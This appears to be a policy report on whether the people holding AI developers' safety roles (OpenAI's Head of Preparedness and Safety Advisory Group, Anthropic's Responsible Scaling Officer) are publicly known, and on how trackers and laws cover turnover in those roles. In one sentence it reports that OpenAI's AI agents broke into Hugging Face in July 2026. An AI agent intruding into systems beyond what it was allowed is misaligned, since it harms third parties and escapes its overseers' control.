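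OpenAI's memos to employees already contained most of what a good public announcement would include: who was leaving, who was taking over, who reported to whom and why. The public learned this within days because Wired saw the memos.

The reorganisation also made it harder for outsiders to tell who was the "safety organization leader" under version 2. It could now be Jain, who ran safety systems, or Glaese, to whom all the safety teams reported. No public statement was found on which of them had taken over the duty.

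Agarwal also left in July, but her departure received much less attention. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* mentioned it in a single line in August, which said she had previously led AI safety teams but did not mention the SAG. Her one-year term as chair should have ended in about February 2026, so she may already have handed over the position. Because she left in July, she could not have been chairing the SAG in a second term when OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September. No public statement naming a successor was found.

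Engadget reported in July that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness. According to the Financial Times, the team he led disbanded about three weeks later.

### August 2026: did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

By 17 August the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quoted the same two sentences from a spokesperson as The Next Web did. After adjusting for time zones, the two articles were marked as updated one minute apart on 18 August, so OpenAI probably sent a prepared statement to several newsrooms.

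According to both accounts, different people now lead different parts of the work. OpenAI says that three areas, including AI self-improvement, have research leaders who all report to Jain.

Scandinaro's position is less certain. In its two-sentence statement, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied his reported move to work on self-improving AI. He could be the unnamed research leader for self-improvement the spokesperson mentioned, which would make him one of several people reporting to Jain, but this is a guess based on the similarity of the two descriptions.

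OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree over whether a Preparedness team still exists. OpenAI's denial could be accurate and the newspaper's report right in substance if the group had kept its name and members, but three leaders divided the work and no single manager or team still assessed the whole range of catastrophic risks. The Next Web noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

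In April 2025, OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work, which complicates both accounts. If so, either OpenAI had gathered the work back into one team by July 2026, perhaps under Scandinaro, or there was less of a central team to disband than the August headlines implied. No public statement was found describing the team between those dates.

Some of the confusion came from the reporting. The Next Web based its article on the Financial Times report and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Even the corrected account was incomplete. OpenAI did not name the three research leaders, who are presumably closest to the test results. It called Jain "our head of safety" but did not mention Glaese, the executive to whom Jain had been reporting since July.

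### What is known since August 2026?

We found no public statement that OpenAI made Jain's appointment permanent, appointed somebody else, or ended the search. As of December 2026, the latest confirmation we found that she held the role was the spokesperson's statement of 18 August. OpenAI has also not publicly named a Head of Preparedness since Scandinaro. We found no answer about either role in OpenAI's November 2026 post on how it manages frontier risk.

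Two personnel changes in October 2026 became public through the people involved. David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, had left after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported his departure based on his own essay in The Atlantic. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that Robinson had led the drafting of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches. His role was not defined by a framework, but he had been responsible for much of what the public reads about the company's safety decisions.

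Mądry announced his return to OpenAI on X on 19 October 2026. He had left the company that May, almost two years after leaving Preparedness. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduced his post along with replies from Altman, dated 20 October, and from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki wrote that he had asked Mądry to work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress and how these should influence OpenAI's strategy.

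Neither report describes Mądry as Head of Preparedness, his old title, or mentions any role for him in approving releases. Altman thanked him for agreeing to "come take this on" but did not say what authority he would have. Infobae observed that OpenAI was regaining someone with direct experience of its evaluation framework just after the company had rated a model Critical for the first time.

### How long did each change take to come out?

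The longest lag measurable from the dates was the two months before Agarwal was publicly named as SAG chair. Her position was also the only one in the sequence that was clearly a role defined in the framework. If Candela had not posted on LinkedIn, Obsolete would have had no reason to ask about the reorganisation that week, and the lag would probably have been longer.

Changes in OpenAI's safety leadership became public within about a week when journalists had good sources inside the company, as with Mądry in 2024 and Heidecke in 2026. Candela's change became public after three weeks, and he chose the timing.

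OpenAI was not the first to report any of the departures. Altman announced the job opening and Scandinaro's arrival on his X account. This fits the suspicion that companies publicise the appointments that reflect well on them. Departures matter at least as much to someone trying to work out who was responsible for a release, because an unreported departure can leave an old name on the public record for months after the person has left.

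OpenAI's disclosure is hard to compare with its competitors'. Anthropic announced a change of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, but we found no similarly documented series of changes at the other developers. OpenAI also gets more press coverage than most of them. The table includes only changes that eventually became public, so it probably makes OpenAI's disclosure look faster than it was.

| When it happened | Change | First public report found | Detection lag | What OpenAI said |
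|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July 2024 | Mądry leaves Preparedness; Candela and Weng take over | The Information, by 23 July | Two to seven days | Altman confirmed it on X by 23 July |
| About mid-February 2025 | Agarwal starts leading the SAG | Obsolete, from a spokesperson, 15 April | About two months | The spokesperson's reply was the disclosure |
| About 24 March 2025 | Candela leaves Preparedness | His LinkedIn post, 14 April | About three weeks | A spokesperson confirmed his move to other work |
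| 27 December 2025 | Altman says OpenAI is hiring a Head of Preparedness | Altman's post on X | None | Altman's post was the disclosure |
| 3 February 2026 | Scandinaro becomes Head of Preparedness | Altman's post on X | Close to none | Altman's post was the disclosure |
| Week of 6 July 2026 | Heidecke announces his exit; Glaese takes a wider role; Jain becomes interim head | Wired, from internal memos, 10 July | A few days at most | Chen gave Wired a statement on Heidecke and Glaese |
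| July 2026 | Agarwal leaves OpenAI | Axios, in August | Unclear, but probably weeks | No public statement was found |
| End of July 2026 | Separate leaders take over the Preparedness team's work | Financial Times, by 17 August | About two and a half weeks | A spokesperson denied disbanding the team and named Jain |
| October 2026 | Mądry returns to work with Pachocki | His post on X, 19 October | Not established | Altman and Pachocki welcomed him on X |

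## What can outside trackers see, and what do they miss?

Reporters uncovered most of the changes at OpenAI. Several organisations also grade developers' safety governance, and others monitor company documents for changes. As of December 2026, we found no tracker that records who holds each role defined in a developer's framework. The graders check whether a role exists on paper, so a developer can leave the role vacant without lowering its grade.

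### How SaferAI scores decision-making

The most detailed rubric comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% on one it covers moderately well, and 75% or more on one it covers in substantial detail. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

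Governance makes up a quarter of the total score, and decision-making makes up a quarter of governance. Anthropic scored 44% for decision-making, the average of four equally weighted items:

- Risk owners, 50%. Ideally the framework specifies who ultimately owns each risk, or at least says that the company has designated responsible executives. Anthropic's framework creates a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) but leaves unclear whether that person owns the risks or advises those who do.
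- Management risk committee, 0%. This item asks for a committee of managers that meets regularly to decide on risk. Anthropic's framework gives the final decision to two individuals, the CEO and the RSO.
- Go/no-go protocols, 75%. The framework describes clearly how the company decides whether to train or release a model.
- Escalation, 50%. Anthropic promises procedures for incidents, including pausing training and restricting access to a model.

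The table below shows the scores for all twelve companies. The last column comes from a separate part of the governance score, on advice and challenge, and is included because it bears directly on the RSO.

| Developer | Decision-making overall | Risk owners | Management risk committee | Go/no-go protocols | Escalation | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 54% | 0% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
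| Anthropic | 44% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 44% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 38% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 34% | 25% | 10% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 30% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 10% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 21% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 19% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
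| Naver | 13% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 5% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

OpenAI scored 0% for a management committee despite having a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), because the rubric scores committees that decide separately from committees that advise. OpenAI scored 90% for an advisory committee.

### Would the score change if the RSO post fell vacant?

If Jared Kaplan left his post as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and Anthropic appointed nobody to replace him, all of Anthropic's scores would stay the same. Stelling and colleagues score only the text of each framework, and the text would still describe an RSO. Anthropic would even keep its 90% for "speak-up culture", which it earned partly by letting staff report breaches to the RSO anonymously, although nobody would be in the post to read the reports.

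Removing the RSO from the text would lower the overall score only slightly. If Anthropic deleted the post and the graders cut the scores for risk ownership and the executive risk officer to zero, decision-making would fall from 44% to 31%, governance from 49% to about 43%, and the overall score from 34% to about 33%. The graders might also mark down other items that mention the officer, but a reader comparing overall scores could easily miss the change.

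SaferAI has a reasonable case for reading only the frameworks. Frameworks contain continuing commitments, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Some companies also publish far more than others. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do better or worse in practice than its framework suggests, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits.

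But some of the rubric's criteria depend on who holds the post. Under the rubric, the executive risk officer should make sure the risk process works but not own the risks, so that the officer stays independent. When Kaplan became RSO, he was also Anthropic's chief science officer. It is fair to question whether someone who leads a company's science can also provide an independent check on its models, but readers can't raise that question from a framework that gives only the officer's title.

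Sandhini Agarwal, the only publicly identified chair of OpenAI's SAG, left the company in July 2026, and no public statement naming a successor was found. The framework's description of the group is the same in every version found, so a grader applying the same rubric would have no reason to lower the 90% score.

The highest marks do not require names either. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, earned its 90% for a management risk committee by listing the members' job titles, such as general counsel and head of technology risk. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Microsoft got the top mark for risk ownership because it delegates authority to designated senior executives, whom its framework describes by function.

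Another criterion is whether a company gives outsiders a clear account of its governance bodies and how they interact. Microsoft scored 90%, OpenAI 75%, Anthropic 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. OpenAI therefore scored higher than Anthropic, although Anthropic has told the public more about who fills the posts.

These scores also apply to old documents. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which it updated in July 2026, but we found no public statement that those ratings record officeholders.

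The rubric did detect one case of a company disclosing less about roles. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named three councils that might review a model. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1, but it is unclear whether this version restored the names.

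### What did developers tell the Future of Life Institute?

Outside trackers can use surveys to ask companies about things their frameworks leave out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines public evidence with a 35-question survey of the companies it grades. This edition, published in July, was the latest found as of December 2026. A panel of seven experts used both sources to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including whistleblower protection, safety testing and company structure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on 7 July that Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

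Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The survey's section on safety practices, frameworks and teams has nine questions, none of which asks who approves a release or who holds any other role defined in a framework.

The closest question is about emergency response. Companies could tick an option for a written plan with "a named incident commander" and a duty roster. Z.ai ticked it, along with every other measure on the list. OpenAI described its "response leads" and on-call staff in its own words, and Anthropic pointed to its published policies. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta. Z.ai's answer indicates that someone inside the company knows who would take charge in an emergency, but it doesn't name the commander. Z.ai also told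 the institute that it had no official safety framework.

In reply to another question, about the names, purposes and sizes of technical safety teams, OpenAI did name two people, although it hadn't been asked to. It wrote that Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems and Mia Glaese led Alignment, and listed Preparedness among their "subteams and projects". It did not mention Dylan Scandinaro, then Head of Preparedness.

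This answer was soon out of date. Three days after Axios covered the index, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that Glaese was taking a wider role. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index could not include these changes. The institute publishes it about twice a year, too seldom to keep up with roles that can change hands within months.

The answer is still useful evidence about the August dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. In spring 2026, OpenAI still listed Preparedness within its safety organisation, but the list mixed teams with projects, so it doesn't show whether Preparedness was a team with its own manager.

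The recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's index concern decision-making powers. The institute wants OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind could address both of its points in its framework without publishing the name of anyone who holds these powers.

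### AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers what companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was last updated on 15 September 2025, before OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness, so it does not reflect later changes. We found no question in it about named officeholders.

It also differs from SaferAI on which companies are doing well. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% overall, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to their focus on what frameworks promise, since other trackers also count things like safety research. Combining several trackers' scores would not show who is in charge of safety decisions, because a company can improve on all these measures without disclosing that.

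The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors AI companies' policies and commitments. No public statement was found on whether it keeps a record of officeholders.

### What does document comparison catch?

Some trackers compare successive copies of a company's web pages, which is much faster than grading them. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service, stores dated copies of a page and gives each one a hash, a code computed from its contents. If two hashes differ, something on the page has changed. The service then shows the old and new wording side by side, counts the sentences added, removed or modified, and rates the severity of the change. Same-day alerts cost $19 a month.

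The service watches several pages, including OpenAI's page for its Frontier Governance Framework. Between 18 and 21 July 2026, the service found one modified sentence out of eight on that page. The "sentence" was a list of suggested articles at the bottom, which now included a new post about long-horizon models. The governance text had not changed.

ConductAtlas's summary also got this small change wrong, saying that the new post had replaced one about teenagers' access to AI. The side-by-side text shows that the post about teenagers had only moved down a place, and that the link that dropped off was to a bug bounty, a reward scheme for finding flaws.

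ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) records the next change, detected on 11 August. OpenAI's page now linked to a new article about cybersecurity. ConductAtlas correctly rated the change as low in severity, but it also wrote that the framework "now leads with" this article, treating a reading suggestion as part of the policy.

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI split up the Preparedness team's work at the end of July, which fell between those two captures. The page did not show any such change. The page also appears to be OpenAI's short announcement of the framework, so OpenAI might be able to revise the framework itself without triggering an alert.

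A tool that compares versions of a policy detects only changes in wording. However often it captures the page, it will miss a new person taking over a role if the policy gives only the title. Anthropic's policy describes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as "a designated member of staff", which remains accurate when someone else takes the job. In October 2024, such a tool could have flagged the RSO's expanded duties but not the new RSO.

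People who know the subject can learn more from a comparison. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, compared Anthropic's old and new policies and explained how its approach to managing risk had changed. Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI had dropped a commitment to let outside testers examine its safeguards. But even experts can't tell from a comparison that an officeholder has changed if the earlier text never named one.

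A tracker could instead watch pages that do contain names, such as lists of board members or employees' online profiles, but this works only if somebody keeps them up to date. Google DeepMind's April 2025 post names three council leaders, but the company has no particular reason to edit a published article when one of them leaves the role. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's LinkedIn profile was more useful, because he updated it to say he was the former Head of Preparedness.

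### What does the OECD's incident monitor record?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports about harm or potential harm from AI. Unlike the document trackers, it covered the reported end of the Preparedness team. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* says OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups.

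The entry is a weak source for what happened. Its summary is AI-generated, and the page carries a warning not to report it as the OECD's official view. The summary presents the dissolution as fact, leaves out OpenAI's denial, and names neither Scandinaro nor Saachi Jain.

The monitor classed the event as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. The reason given was that OpenAI had removed dedicated oversight of catastrophic risks. An ordinary handover from one competent SAG chair to another would probably not qualify as a hazard, even though outsiders would need the new name to know who was responsible. Because the monitor starts from press articles, it also can't help outsiders detect a change sooner if no journalist has noticed it.

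### Why developers that name people seem to have more turnover

An outsider can notice that an officeholder has left only if the person's name was already public or someone leaks or announces the departure. Developers that publish names therefore generate more reports of turnover than those that don't, even if their staff leave at the same rate.

Suppose two developers each have ten safety posts, and three of the ten change hands every year. The first developer publishes all ten officeholders' names, and the second publishes two. If outsiders notice every change in a named post and none in the others, they will report three changes a year at the first developer and an average of 0.6 at the second, where only a fifth of the posts are named. The first will appear to have five times as much turnover, even though the actual rates are the same.

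Anthropic names the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the public could follow several arrivals and a departure in 2026. OpenAI appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms, so every seat filled when version 2 of its Preparedness Framework appeared in April 2025 must have come up for renewal by December 2026. We found no report of an ordinary member joining or leaving. OpenAI may have reappointed everyone, but half the group may just as easily have changed.

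At OpenAI, the best-documented changes are in the Head of Preparedness post, which is outside the framework. The public record contains almost nothing about the group that reviews each release.

Leaks, chance disclosures and heavy press coverage weaken the effect at OpenAI, but outsiders can't depend on them to learn about Microsoft's unnamed delegates or xAI's "risk owners".

A tracker that only counted reported departures would therefore penalise openness. It should divide the number of changes by the number of named posts, and mark unnamed posts as unknown instead of assuming they had no changes. In the example, the first developer would have three changes in ten named posts and the second an average of 0.6 in two, so both would show the true rate of 30%. With only two named posts, the second developer's rate would vary widely from year to year, and the tracker would need to show how few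 posts it was based on.

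## What must developers tell regulators and the public about who is responsible?

Outside trackers depend on what developers publish, and the law requires little. As of December 2026, we found no law or official code that requires an AI developer to publish the name of the person who approves a model's release. California requires large developers to publish their governance practices. The European Union's code calls for a much fuller account of who is responsible for what, but mostly by role rather than by name, and the complete version goes to a regulator. New York will soon require names, but only those of a company's large owners and the people who answer official enquiries.

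| Law or accord | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer describe roles? | Must it name anyone? | Must it report a change of person? | Who sees the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Governance practices, not necessarily posts | No | No | The public |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, in some detail | No express duty | No express duty | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
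| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | Large owners and three contacts for official enquiries | Yes, if the change is material | A state office sees the contacts; the public sees the framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Provides for annual audits | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Asks for a board committee and an outside auditor | Not established | Not established | Not established |

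### California's SB 53

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the Act as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", put it into practice and publish it prominently on its website, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a digest of the bill. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. OpenAI's compliance document includes among these the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

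Only one of the topics a framework must cover, "internal governance controls," bears directly on responsibility. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists it alongside risk assessment, mitigation and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't require companies to give job titles or names when describing these controls, so a company could write only that senior executives review every release.

Developers may redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They can leave out their officers' names without citing any of these grounds, because the Act doesn't require the names.

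The duty to update has the same limit. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* summarises it as a duty to publish the framework and keep it current. OpenAI has promised to assess its framework at least once every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, the same periods the Act sets. But a framework that gives only a job title stays current when someone new takes the job, so the change doesn't trigger the 30-day deadline.

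The civil penalties are up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A developer faces no penalty for not disclosing who holds a post, because that isn't a violation. But a developer must implement its framework as well as publish it, so a company that promised to have a safety officer and then left the job vacant might be in breach.

California would first have to learn of the vacancy. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a resignation is not such an incident. An employee might report the vacancy instead. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes stronger protection for employees who report AI safety violations, but it is unclear whether a vacancy would count as a violation.

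Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the Act with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. It questioned whether a law built on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. The Act also falls short in requiring developers to disclose who makes decisions.

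### What Anthropic and OpenAI published in response

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law. According to Anthropic's post, its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It also covers the company's tests, safeguards and incident response. The post names nobody and does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). It is unclear whether the framework itself does either.

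Anthropic keeps its California compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). It describes the policy as voluntary and as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. If the RSO appears only in the policy, Anthropic could leave the post empty without failing to implement its California framework, though it would be breaking its own promise to maintain the position. If the framework also gives the RSO duties, the state could have grounds to act on a vacancy.

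Anthropic argued in the same post that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models improve or competition grows. The argument is plausible for a commitment to run a specific test, because a company that dropped the test would have to publish a changed framework. It is less convincing for a commitment that depends on a particular person doing a job. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law has the same gap. Its five elements include published frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protection, but no duty to disclose who is responsible.

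OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026, names no individual. It serves as both the company's California compliance framework and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU.

The section on responsibility mostly assigns it to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". A regulator can learn from this which company to fine, but not who inside OpenAI judged a model safe enough to release. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which identifies people only by title.

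Its account of the decision is even vaguer. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not say who approves it. The written justification for accepting the risk draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the SAG's review was a fixed step. The new phrase may apply only to the outside experts, but read literally, it lets OpenAI write the justification without the SAG.

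The procedure for changing the document does mention individual posts. The table lists each post with what the public knew about its holder in December 2026.

| Body or post | Part in the Frontier Governance Framework | Publicly known holder |
|---|---|---|
| Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversees systemic risk in the EU; receives material updates | Not established |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Receives material updates | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, September 2026; three others last named in 2024 |
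| SAG | Makes recommendations on risk; may propose updates | None since Sandhini Agarwal left in July 2026 |
| Head of Safety Systems | May propose updates | Saachi Jain, last named in August 2026 |
| Head of Preparedness | May propose updates | None since about July 2026, by press accounts |
| Chief information security officer, chief compliance officer, general counsel | May propose updates | Not established |

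The Irish directors should be easy to identify, since Ireland keeps a public register of company directors, but they are not closely involved in the decision to release a model.

The list unexpectedly includes the Head of Preparedness, a post the Preparedness Framework does not mention. The post became a framework-defined role in May 2026, when it gained the right to propose updates. Its only holder apparently left the post about two months later.

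The vacancy in the Head of Preparedness post probably does not put OpenAI in breach of SB 53. The Head of Preparedness is one of several people who may propose updates, so the procedure works without one. If OpenAI had promised that the Head of Preparedness would sign every risk assessment, it could not keep that promise while the post was empty. Giving officers options instead of duties therefore also protects a company if one of them leaves.

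### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are highly capable models that could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with those duties. Providers may show compliance in other ways, and following the Code does not conclusively prove it.

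The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more specific than SB 53 about responsibility. A company that signs must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Commission will presume that it has done so if it makes four kinds of assignment, where they suit the risks of its models:

- Oversight goes to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
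- Ownership of the risks goes to the executives whose work may create them, such as the head of research or head of product. They pass parts of the job to operational managers.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance, meaning a check on whether the whole process is adequate, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body.

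Every item concerns a post, but a regulator can hardly check the rule on monitoring without knowing something about the person who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, who was also Anthropic's chief science officer, might have fit the Code's description of a risk owner but hardly that of the independent monitor. A company could disclose such an overlap without naming the officer, by listing the officer's other jobs.

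The company's framework must describe how it allocates these responsibilities. The company must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it or an update. The Code does not expressly require the framework to name individuals, so the office will see names there only if the company included them.

A handover alone doesn't clearly trigger an update either. Signatories must keep the description of responsibilities up to date, with a changelog giving the reasons for each revision. They must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something has materially undermined it or their adherence to it. The Code's examples, which don't include a responsible person leaving, are changes in how models are developed, serious incidents and changes in the risks.

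These assessments could still reveal a long vacancy. Each one covers whether the company has followed its framework, including any failures and the reasons for them. A company that had promised an independent monitoring executive but had none for six months should have to record the vacancy.

Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Of the provisions covered here, this comes closest to decision disclosure, although the Code does not specify that the record include who decided. Reports of serious incidents must cover nine kinds of information, from the dates and victims to an analysis of the root cause, but not who approved the model's release.

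The public is entitled to far less than the regulator. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary if all its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, certain reference models. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with California, where the framework itself must be public. The regulator in Brussels may therefore have a good idea of who is responsible at a company while outsiders have only the summary.

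OpenAI's public summary identifies the Irish board as the body responsible for oversight, but does not say which executives own the risks, which executive monitors them or who provides assurance. The version OpenAI keeps for the AI Office may include all of this, but the public has no way of knowing whether it does.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency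 reports. A developer that names no responsible person in its California framework can therefore also leave one out in New York.

New York, unlike California, requires large developers to register. Under the law's registration section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must include a primary, secondary and tertiary contact to receive enquiries about the law from the office and other government bodies.

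The section doesn't require the contacts to have any say over a model's release, so a developer could list its chief safety officer or three lawyers. The public won't learn who the contacts are, because the office must leave their details out of its published list of registered developers.

The law requires developers to tell the state about their major owners, but not about the executives who approve releases. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. If Anthropic completes the share sale it filed for in October 2026, its statement to New York could therefore name fewer people than before, although its securities filings would include some of the same information.

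Developers must renew the statement every two years, and also whenever the model changes owners or the information in the statement changes materially. Replacing the primary contact would presumably count as a material change, so New York would require notice when that person leaves but not when the person who decides whether to release a model leaves. Filing false information, or failing to file, can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

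This could change without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the department has broad power to make rules. On a natural reading, the office could add a line to the form for who approves releases. A developer would then probably have to file again whenever the person in that role changed, with a daily penalty for failing to correct the old filing. The section does not specify how many days a developer has to file after a change, so the office would have to set that too. We found no public statement that the office plans to require this information.

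The same office will collect reports of critical safety incidents. According to Morrison Foerster, each report must include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved a model in internal use. As with the EU's incident reports, the required contents do not include the name of the person who approved the model.

### Illinois SB 315 and the White House accord

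Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits. We found no public statement on whether the auditors must check who holds a safety role. Even if they need only compare a developer's conduct with its framework, an auditor who asked to interview the RSO or see a review group's minutes would soon discover any empty post. Whether the public heard about it would depend on how much of the audit the developer had to publish.

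The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, but it covers more companies than have so far been open about who is responsible for safety decisions.

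The accord calls for something that largely exists at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have a board committee concerned with safety, and the names of most or all members are public. The accord could make more difference at Meta or xAI, where no one has been identified as holding a role defined in the company's framework. No public statement was found that the accord requires any company to name the committee's members, the auditor or the managers who run the internal controls.

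### How have authorities learned of vacancies?

None of the documented changes at OpenAI first became public through an official inquiry, although officials may have learned of some of them privately.

The Democratic senators who wrote to Sam Altman on 22 July 2024 came closest to asking who held such a post, though it is not established that they did ask. OpenAI had reassigned Aleksander Mądry, its Head of Preparedness, only days earlier. If the senators did ask, press reports of the reassignment, out by 23 July, would have answered them before OpenAI could reasonably have been expected to reply.

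Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened in July, the same month OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure and an interim head took over. A good inquiry would therefore cover who was in charge of the relevant tests at the time and who that person reported to. We found no public statement on whether Hawley asked about either.

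European authorities have only recently gained the power to require developers to say who is responsible. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by requesting information. The Commission issued information requests that month. It is not established whether it asked about responsible people or reporting lines. The Code provides for confidential treatment of information that companies send to the AI Office under it, so the Commission could learn who holds a role without the public finding out.

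## Did naming the responsible person improve conduct in banking and auditing?

AI law mostly does not require developers to name the person who approves a release, but regulators in banking and auditing have for years required firms to identify responsible people, with mixed results. Most British banks and insurers in one survey said behaviour had improved, but the rules that identified their managers also screened them and exposed them to penalties, so any improvement can't be attributed to naming alone. Studies of auditors better isolate the effect of naming. One found better audits in the United Kingdom, while studies in the Netherlands and the United States found little or no immediate change.

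The rules also require different kinds of disclosure. British financial rules require naming who holds a post (holder disclosure). Audit rules require naming who led a particular audit, which is close to decision disclosure. US securities rules require companies to announce when certain executives and directors join or leave (change disclosure).

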